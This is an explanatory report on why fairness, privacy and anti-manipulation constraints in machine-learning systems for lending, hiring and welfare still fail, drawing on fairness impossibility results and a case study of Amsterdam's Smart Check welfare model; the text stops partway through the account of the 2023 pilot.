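# Why machine-learning systems built with fairness, privacy and anti-manipulation constraints still fail in lending, hiring and public services

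## How ethical constraints are built into a decision system

Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and whose benefit claim needs a closer look. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past records, such as the files of earlier borrowers, to estimate an outcome for new people. Such models can discriminate, expose personal data or enable manipulation, so many institutions add safeguards. A fairness constraint is a condition on the model's outputs, such as equal error rates for men and women. Privacy protections limit what anyone can learn about the people in the training data. Anti-manipulation measures aim to stop a system from steering its users or users from tricking the system.

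*To Improve Algorithms, Embed Human Principles Into Code* (Kearns and Roth, 2019), an excerpt from the book *The Ethical Algorithm*, argues that ethical values should be built into software because hiring conscientious engineers is not enough. Nobody speaks of an ethical hammer, because the person who swings it is responsible for what it does. But people let learned models make decisions without supervision, and these models are often too complex for even their designers to predict what they will do. Kearns and Roth attribute the documented harms to the standard design principles that well-trained engineers carefully apply, rather than to bigoted or incompetent programmers.

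A year later, *Ethical Algorithm Design*, by Kearns and Roth, explained that training pushes a model towards one goal, usually low average error or high profit, and guarantees nothing else. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of applicants. A model that errs on 5% of the majority and 25% of the minority has an average error of 7%, while one that errs on 8% of the majority and 10% of the minority has an average error of 8.2%. Ordinary training produces the first model, without anyone intending to harm the minority. Kearns and Roth propose defining the neglected value precisely and making it part of the problem that the computer solves. They concede that no formal definition captures everything people mean by "privacy" or "fairness", that researchers have not agreed on the right definitions of fairness, and that most of this work studies algorithms in isolation from the institutions around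 them.

### One loan application, from data to recorded outcome

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a sequence that most of these systems share. When a woman applies for a loan, for example, the lender turns her application and credit file into features: her income, past payments, requested amount and postcode. At this stage the lender can delete protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. But this leaves proxies, which are permitted variables, such as the postcode, that carry information about a protected attribute.

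A model then converts her features into a score, such as a 14% chance of default. The lender trained that model on records of past borrowers. Each record has a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. The lender adds privacy protections and many fairness constraints during this training, long before she applies.

The lender then applies a threshold. If it makes money on loans with a default risk below 18%, it approves her at 14% and would refuse her at 20%. The lender can also impose a fairness constraint at this step by moving the threshold for one group without changing the model. A human reviewer may check the decision before it goes out, and an auditor may later examine thousands of decisions together.

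After making a loan, the lender records whether the borrower repaid, and that record becomes a label for the next model. Refused applicants leave no such record because they had no loan to repay. Baumann points to the resulting loop in credit, where scores affect who borrows, borrowing affects repayment histories, and those histories affect later scores.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply for loans, and the lender refuses everyone the model flags as likely to default. The numbers below are invented.

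| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (refused) | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged (approved) | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group that truly has the outcome, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Four other measures come directly from the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that gets the loan | 750 / 1,000 | 75% |
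| False positive rate | Among people who would repay, the share wrongly flagged | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| False discovery rate | Among flagged people, the share wrongly flagged | 100 / 250 | 40% |

The last three figures have the same numerator, the 100 people wrongly refused. They differ only in their denominators, but a lender that equalises one of them across groups will not generally equalise the others.

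The selection rate has the longest regulatory history. US employment guidelines contain a "four-fifths rule", which requires the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) takes this rule as a starting point. If the group in the table has the highest rate, at 75%, every other group needs at least 60%. Researchers call the stricter requirement of equal selection rates demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen by accident when the lender has little data on the second group.

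Calibration is a property of the score, so it cannot be read from the table. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. If 30% of the men with a given score default, so do 30% of the women with that score. Calibration does not make refusals equally reliable across groups. If the flagged men all have a 90% chance of default and the flagged women all have a 60% chance, even a perfectly calibrated score has a false discovery rate of 10% for men and 40% for women.

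None of these measures can show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two constructed cases. In one, the best score draws on a stand-in for race, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which differs between groups and directly predicts repayment. The pattern of scores, outcomes and group membership is identical in both cases, so any test that uses only those quantities must give both scores the same result, even though only the first profiles people. Passing such a test therefore does not prove that a system is fair, and Hardt and colleagues recommend using these measures to find problems that need investigation.

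### Training under a constraint

With a measure in hand, a designer can add it to the training problem. Write error(h) for the share of people whose outcome the model h predicts wrongly, rₐ(h) for the share of group a that it flags, and r(h) for the share it flags overall. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues use, fair training means:

minimise error(h), subject to |rₐ(h) − r(h)| ≤ c for every group a

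The number c is the most that any group's rate may differ from the overall rate. If the model flags 25% of all applicants and c is 0.02, it may flag between 23% and 27% of each group, so no two groups can differ by more than four percentage points. If c is zero, every group's rate must be the same. To limit gaps in false positive rates, the designer computes the group and overall rates only among people who would repay. Calibration and equal false discovery rates do not fit this form, because their denominators depend on whom the model flags.

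The training procedure enforces the cap through penalties. It trains a model, raises the penalty for flagging members of any group that the model flags too often, and trains again. Suppose 20% of applicants are in group B, the rest are in group A, and each wrong prediction normally carries a penalty of 1. The procedure might add 0.2 to the penalty for flagging someone in B. The adjustments must cancel when weighted by group size, so it subtracts 0.05 from the penalty for flagging someone in A. A model that minimises the expected penalty flags a person with default probability p whenever (1 − p) plus the adjustment is less than p. The adjustments therefore move the cutoff from 50% for everyone to 60% for B and 47.5% for A. When a model has group membership as an input, constrained training amounts to setting different thresholds for different groups.

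The guarantee is weakest for groups with few records, whose members may need it most. The cap holds on the training records, but for new applicants it holds only up to a sampling error. That error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of records from the group, so it is ten times as large for a group with 100 records as for one with 10,000.

### Three places to intervene

Designers can act before, during or after training. Before training, they can reweight the data. Suppose group B makes up 20% of past borrowers, and 20% of all borrowers defaulted. If group and default were unrelated, defaulters from B would make up 4% of the records. If they actually make up 8%, each of those records gets a weight of one half. During training, designers can impose the cap above. After training, they can adjust the threshold for each group without changing the model.

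Hardt and colleagues calculated what threshold adjustment would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as defaulting if any account fell at least 90 days behind over the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed that a loan is profitable when at least 82% of similar borrowers do not default. A single race-blind cutoff kept 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. "Equal opportunity", which requires the lender to approve the same share of would-be repayers in each group (equal false positive rates, in the table's terms), kept 92.8%. "Equalised odds", which also requires the lender to approve the same share of would-be defaulters in each group, kept 80.2%. Demographic parity kept 69.8%. Equalised odds costs so much because the lender has to classify every group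 as poorly as the group whose scores predict default least accurately. Repayers of every race were also slightly less likely to qualify under equalised odds than under equal opportunity.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention (reweighting, threshold adjustment and constrained training) on research data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, holding back a quarter of each data set for testing. Almost every method cut the gaps between groups substantially with little loss of accuracy, although error rose more on Dutch census data. Reweighting often left a substantial gap. Threshold adjustment made the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than constrained training, and it needs each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision. Overall, constrained training did at least as well as the alternatives.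 The results are encouraging, but the test records resembled the training data and no lender or employer was using the models.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Constraints on group averages guarantee little to any one applicant. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead constrains how differently a system can treat any two people. It assumes a distance between them, from 0 to 1, that measures how different they are for the task at hand. The system may decide partly at random, but two people's chances of an outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other must have at least a 70% chance. Within those limits, the lender minimises its own losses, which it can define as it likes.

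Dwork and colleagues want the distance measure to be public and open to challenge, so their proposal does not rely on trusting the lender. They expect that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They want to rule out abuses ranging from open discrimination to redlining, which means denying financial services to neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. The proposal works only if someone can supply the measure. Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of the framework, and much of the later work has fallen back on group measures, which do not require agreement on a distance measure.

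### Privacy and the two meanings of manipulation

The same paper shows that its fairness condition generalises differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Kearns and Roth describe this as plausible deniability, because nobody can do much better than guess whether a given person's record was used in the computation. The guarantee does not cover patterns across the population. A lender can train a differentially private model, learn from it that people with several recent credit applications default more often, infer that a woman with several applications is a higher risk, and refuse her a loan. This does not breach the guarantee, even if her record was in the training data.

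"Manipulation" refers to two different problems, one of which is a system that steers people. Dwork and colleagues open their paper with a 2010 press report about a credit card company that used a tracking network's profiles to choose which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. They worried that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers, which is illegal. This steering happens before anyone applies, so a constraint on approvals cannot prevent it.

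The other problem is people who game a system. The Santa Fe Institute's notice of *The Ethical Algorithm* mentions users who game search engines, spam filters and navigation apps. A loan applicant might move a debt off the books for a month, which improves the score without reducing the risk. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their data in this way. The remedies can conflict, because publishing the rules helps customers notice steering but also lets applicants see what to change.

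### What the law forbids, and how a safeguard can fail

Anti-discrimination law limits the choice of safeguard. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself in a decision. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and it is typically unlawful only if the practice also lacks a legitimate business justification. Separate thresholds for each race reduce disparate impact but look very much like disparate treatment. In 2026, the US federal consumer-finance regulator dropped disparate impact from its credit rules. Two organisations have sued to stop the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

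A safeguard that satisfies the law can still achieve little or do harm. Reweighting, for example, can leave most of a gap in place, and Baumann identifies fairness constraints that leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. Kearns and Roth argue that hiding demographic information can fail in both ways, because other data reveal it anyway and because applying one model to different populations can widen the differences in error.

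An evaluator needs each group's results with and without a safeguard to tell whether it helps or harms people, because the size of the remaining gap does not show this. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay in one group and 80% in another, then adds a constraint and approves 80% in both. The constraint has closed the gap by lowering approvals in the first group, without raising them in the second.

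## Why fairness measures conflict with one another

An institution that adds a fairness constraint has to pick a measure, as Amsterdam did when it chose the false positive share for its welfare model. Equalising every measure at once is usually mathematically impossible. This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both claims were correct.

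### The identity behind the conflict

Her result fits lending equally well. In a group of N applicants, it links the base rate, p, and the false positive rate, FPR, to two other quantities:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.

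The group contains pN would-be defaulters, and the model flags TPR × pN of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Now take two groups with different base rates and a model that has the same PPV (50%) and the same TPR (60%) in both.

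| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 120 / 800 = 15% | 60 / 900 = 6.7% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model finds the same share of defaulters in each, but a group A applicant who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused. The lender cannot fix this without giving up something else. To lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping PPV at 50%, it could flag only about 53 of the 200 defaulters, a TPR of 27%. To raise group B's false positive rate to 15% at the same PPV, it would have to flag 135 repayers and 135 defaulters, but group B has only 100 defaulters.

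In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a risk score had the same PPV (the share of flagged defendants who reoffend) and the same TPR (the share of reoffenders who are flagged) for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The COMPAS risk score also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

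### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. Calibration within each group means that people in either group who score 30%, for example, have a 30% chance of the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it. All three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

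Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal the group's base rate, p. If borrowers who would default score x on average and those who would repay score y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Suppose defaulters average 60% in both groups above. Repayers must then average 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B. When p differs between groups but x is the same, the two values of y can match only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. When p is the same, even a useless model that gives everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions.

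The theorem holds however the scores come about, so replacing the model with a loan officer does not help.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither result implies that improving one measure must worsen the others. Suppose the lender had started with a poorer model that wrongly flagged 180 people in group A instead of 120. PPV would have been 40% in group A and 50% in group B, and the false positive rates would have been 22.5% and 6.7%. Better data that cut the wrong flags to 120 would close the gap in PPV and also narrow the gap in false positive rates from 15.8 percentage points to 8.3. The measures conflict only when no such improvement is left. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common measures and found 12 combinations (seven pairs and five sets of three) that can be satisfied exactly at the same time but to which no other measure can be added.

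The theorems also concern exact equality, which few institutions demand. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps between groups shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that the impossibility weakens gradually as the constraints loosen. How much the measures conflict under a realistic tolerance is therefore a practical question.

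In the worked example, a tolerance of five percentage points is enough to satisfy all three measures at once. Suppose the lender raises the cutoff for group A, so that it flags 202 people instead of 240, and 110 of them would default. TPR is now 55% in group A and 60% in group B, PPV is 54.5% and 50%, and the false positive rates are 11.5% and 6.7%. But repayers in group A still face 1.7 times the risk of a wrongful refusal that repayers in group B face. When the rates are low, a small tolerance in percentage points can permit a large relative difference.

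Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, worked out the general case for false positive rates, false negative rates (one minus TPR) and accuracy. If the base rates differ by ε and each measure may differ by up to γ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that satisfy the constraints is

4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

When base rates differ by 20 points, a tolerance of five points allows 75% of the pairs, and a tolerance of two points allows 36%. These figures overstate a lender's options because they include useless models, such as one that makes both kinds of error 90% of the time.

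Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real data sets, using PPV instead of accuracy. For each task, they searched for a list of people that would approximately satisfy all three constraints without lowering PPV. In Taiwanese loan data, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, they found one at every list length they tried. In data on a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban ones, they found none. They also found none for the exam in Ukrainian, even though the base rates for the two sexes were only 6.4 points apart.

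This search used the recorded outcomes, but a lender has only the applicants' features, so a fair list may exist that no available model could find. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence for practice. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, they adjusted the outputs of trained models and narrowed the gaps in selection rates, error rates and predictive values together, with little loss of performance. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by using more than one output. The theorems concern a single output, so a designer can require calibration of one and equal error rates of another.

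### Passing for each sex and each race, failing for their combinations

So far the groups have been given in advance. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can hide unfairness to subgroups within them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the lender approves only Black men and white women.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
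| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can approve half of each sex and half of each race, satisfying demographic parity on both attributes, and still refuse every Black woman. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard methods to real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common remedies, including reweighting and adjustments after training, often satisfy the constraints for single attributes but substantially violate them for combinations of attributes.

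No imperfect model can be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect a large family of subgroups defined by simple rules on protected attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ combinations, so 18 attributes give 262,144. The amount of data needed to estimate a rate for every combination to a given precision grows only in proportion to d, but searching through the combinations is difficult.

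Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a simple rule that predicts a label slightly better than chance. If a rule can predict whom the model flags from protected attributes alone, it also describes a subgroup that the model flags too often. No efficient method is expected to solve the problem in every case, but ordinary learning methods often do well in practice. The training procedure adds penalties round by round, much as Agarwal and colleagues' does, but in each round an auditing step searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, weighted by its size. On a research data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, the procedure approximately equalised false positive rates across the subgroups, and the model still made useful predictions.

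Fairness measures also conflict more when groups are defined by combinations of traits. A group's base rate is an average of its subgroups' base rates, so the widest gap among subgroups is at least as wide as the gap between the groups. Bell and colleagues conclude that fewer models will satisfy several measures at once when groups are defined this way.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently, is the counterpart for scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every subgroup of a large family. Suppose that 15% of all applicants with a score of 15% default, but 25% of the older women among them do. An auditing step finds this subgroup, the training procedure raises those women's scores towards 25%, and the search continues until every remaining error is within tolerance. This makes the scores more accurate, but if subgroups have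 different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a multicalibrated score still violates at least one of the balance conditions.

Its guarantee is also limited to subgroups that someone specified in advance or that the auditor caught, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Large errors for small subgroups can still be missed, because the usual measure multiplies each subgroup's error by its share of the population. A 20-point error for people who make up 0.5% of applicants counts as only 0.1 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst error after dividing by that share.

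Companies have made little use of multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, attributes this to three problems with existing methods: engineers have to list the subgroups by hand, the methods do not scale, and they can harm other aspects of performance. The paper's method is meant to avoid these problems.

### Constraints that everyone would reject

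A more radical criticism is that equalising these measures is often the wrong goal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that popular fairness constraints typically make decisions worse by every relevant standard, sometimes even for the groups the constraints are supposed to protect.

The simplest case Corbett-Davies and colleagues give is diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, testing makes sense for anyone whose risk exceeds 2%, whatever their race. They use a cutoff of 1.5%, following a published recommendation. In a sample of about 15,000 US adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes, and the cutoff selected 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans for screening. To screen 75% of both groups, a clinic would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian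 patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. This would harm people in both groups and benefit nobody, because some Asian patients would miss a test worth having and some white patients would undergo one that was not worth it.

Unlike screening, college admission has a fixed number of places, and people disagree about how to fill them. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) assume that an admissions committee wants to admit more students who will graduate and more students from an under-represented race, though members may weigh the two aims differently. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if there is another policy, within the available places, that every member would prefer whatever their weighting.

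The proof that constraints lead to such policies compares the number of choices the college has with the number of conditions it must meet. An undominated policy sets one cutoff per race and admits everyone above it, because otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one of the same race. With two races and a fixed number of places, choosing one cutoff determines the other, so the college has only one free choice. Equalised odds requires equal admission rates across races both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not, and one free choice can satisfy both conditions only by coincidence. The proof shows that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies equalised odds is strongly dominated.

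A stricter condition, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if their race, and its effects on their schooling and test scores, had been different. Under mild assumptions, the only admissions policy that satisfies it is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance.

The theorem does not cover every constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that demographic parity and equal false positive rates each impose only one equality, so an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy them. Such constraints can still backfire. They tested several on data modelled on the records of about 48,600 hospital patients, with places for 2% of them in a programme for people with complex needs. The unconstrained rule chose the patients most likely to incur high costs. Equalising false negative rates, so that the programme missed the same share of high-cost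 patients in each race, reduced the number of high-cost patients enrolled from 758 to 747 and the number of Black patients enrolled from 205 to 113. Black patients were more likely to incur high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of them, and equalising the rates meant setting a higher threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and the same constraint enrolled more Black patients.

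So far, this section has taken the risk scores and the stated goals as given, but either can be wrong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring everything else it knows about them. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants. In the hospital data, cost was a poor label for need. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions. A parity constraint can help when labels are biased. If doctors had diagnosed only half of one group's diabetes cases, a patient in that group with a recorded risk of 1% would really have a risk of 2%, and a lower cutoff for the group would be right. But a parity constraint would produce the right cutoff only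 by luck. In the hospital data, equalising false negative rates made matters worse for the patients whose needs the label understated, and a better label would address the problem directly.

The assumption about goals is more restrictive, because the theorem covers only people who care about total results and agree on how to rank applicants of the same race. It does not cover someone who values equal error rates for their own sake, or who thinks applicants have a right to a certain procedure. The better alternative may also be unlawful, since it generally needs a separate cutoff for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Equalised odds usually needs race-specific decisions too. The theorem shows that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. In the hospital data, the constraint reduced the number of high-cost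 patients selected by 1.5% and the number of Black patients selected by 45%.

The argument gives institutions good reason to calculate who gains and loses before they impose a constraint. It shows that everyone who shares the stated goals would reject the constrained policy, though people with other goals might accept it.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier and the limits of data

Institutions can compare the alternatives along a fairness-accuracy frontier, which *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines as the set of models that no other model beats. One model beats another if it does at least as well on each group's error and on the gap between them, and better on at least one of the three. A model that errs on 8% of group A and 10% of group B therefore beats one that errs on 9% and 12%. It does not beat a model that errs on 10% of both groups,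 because that model has no gap, even though its error is no lower for either group. The frontier can therefore include levelling down, where the gap closes because one group is treated less accurately and the other gains nothing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also defines a frontier that ignores the gap, under which the model with errors of 8% and 10% beats the one with 10% for both groups.

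Earlier work assumed that the designer knows the whole population. Fallah and colleagues, in a paper revised in October 2026, study a designer who has limited data and must use the same linear model for both groups, as US lending law is commonly read to require. The designer chooses how much weight to give each group's error and fits the model accordingly. Part of the shift caused by sampling error raises one group's error and lowers the other's by amounts that cancel in the weighted total, so a lender that monitors only that total can miss a change in who bears the errors.

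Equal sample sizes do not solve this. In a simulation with 15 features and 30 records per group, one group's features varied 2.5 times as much as the other's, and that group's error rose more on average. If similar characteristics predict default in both groups, the lender should collect more records from the group that has more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If the predictors differ sharply, and the lender cannot learn about its applicants' characteristics from other sources, it should collect similar numbers of records from each group. These results come from theory and synthetic data, and the exact bounds apply to linear models with two groups.

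Two papers from 2026 address further gaps between the theoretical frontier and what an institution can measure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* covers cases, such as lending, where outcomes are visible for only some people. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the best trade-off any model could achieve. Its guarantees apply when the designer decides in advance how heavily to penalise unfairness. A regulator is more likely to set a maximum gap between groups, say two percentage points, and ask for the lowest error within that limit. The method can estimate this too, but it then uses the data to choose the penalty, so the guarantees do not directly carry over.

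## Biased labels and changed conditions: Amsterdam's welfare model

The measures described so far assume that recorded outcomes are correct and that future applicants will resemble past ones. In Amsterdam both assumptions were doubtful. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and gave it nearly every safeguard that specialists in "responsible AI" recommend. Smart Check passed its fairness test after a correction for bias, but in a live pilot in 2023 it was biased again, this time against the opposite groups.

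Outsiders know a lot about this case because the city released its code and ran journalists' tests on records it could not legally share. The fullest technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had earlier examined Rotterdam's welfare model.

### The aims and the model

The Dutch government had already used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam's officials set out to do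 better.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, because anyone who receives too much must pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from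 debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its features so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

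The labels came from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, each marked as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that these judgments were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly marked more non-Dutch people as investigation-worthy, the model would learn to do the same. Officials knew of this danger in general terms, since the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) names training data as the main source of bias.

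### What the first model did

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which counts wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation does harm, so each group should bear the same burden of them. Lighthouse published these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
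| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The table also reveals the base rates, because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not investigation-worthy:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 13.70 / 25.86, or 0.53, so the base rate p is about 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 17.68 / 43.88, or 0.40, so p is about 60%. These rates are far too high for ordinary applicants, so the table seems to cover cases much like the past investigations in the training data.

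How biased the model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse reports that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, which matches the ratio of the false positive shares (17.68 / 13.70 = 1.29). But among people who did not deserve investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged (43.88 / 25.86 = 1.70). By the false discovery rate, the model looks biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag was more often wrong for them.

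Journalists blur these measures when they write only that a group was more likely to be "wrongly flagged", and Lighthouse sometimes calls the city's target the false positive rate in its own analysis. The two targets require different models. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, a model that wrongly flags 14% of each whole group has false positive rates of 26% and 35%. It meets the city's standard exactly, but a non-Dutch applicant whose application is in order is about 30% more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

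The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, whose errors more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

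### Reweighting the training data

The city reweighted its training data to correct the bias by nationality. Kamiran and Calders developed this technique to remove discrimination from training data without changing any labels.

Suppose the training data had held 600 people with a Western nationality, 47% of them labelled investigation-worthy (the base rate for the Dutch group), and 400 with a non-Western nationality, 60% of them given that label (the rate for the non-Dutch group). Then 522 of the 1,000 people would have the label. If nationality and label were unrelated, 52.2% of each group would have it. The weight for each combination of nationality and label is the number of people expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

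| Training cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 282 | 313 | 1.11 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 318 | 287 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 209 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 191 | 1.20 |

After weighting, both groups have the same base rate. A feature that predicted the label only because it was more common among non-Western applicants no longer helps the model. Scores tend to fall for non-Western applicants and rise for Western applicants.

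The method removes the whole difference in base rates, which is right if caseworkers' prejudice produced all of it. If some of the difference was real, the weights make the model underestimate errors in one group and overestimate them in the other. The formula also doesn't include false positives, so the city had to check afterwards whether the groups' shares of them had become equal. Holistic AI, which distributes software for the method, nevertheless tells users that training on the weighted data ensures a model free from discrimination.

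On the city's test data, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse under the corrected one. The city had not looked at parenthood or tried to correct the bias against men.

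Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of side effect. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or just those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July.

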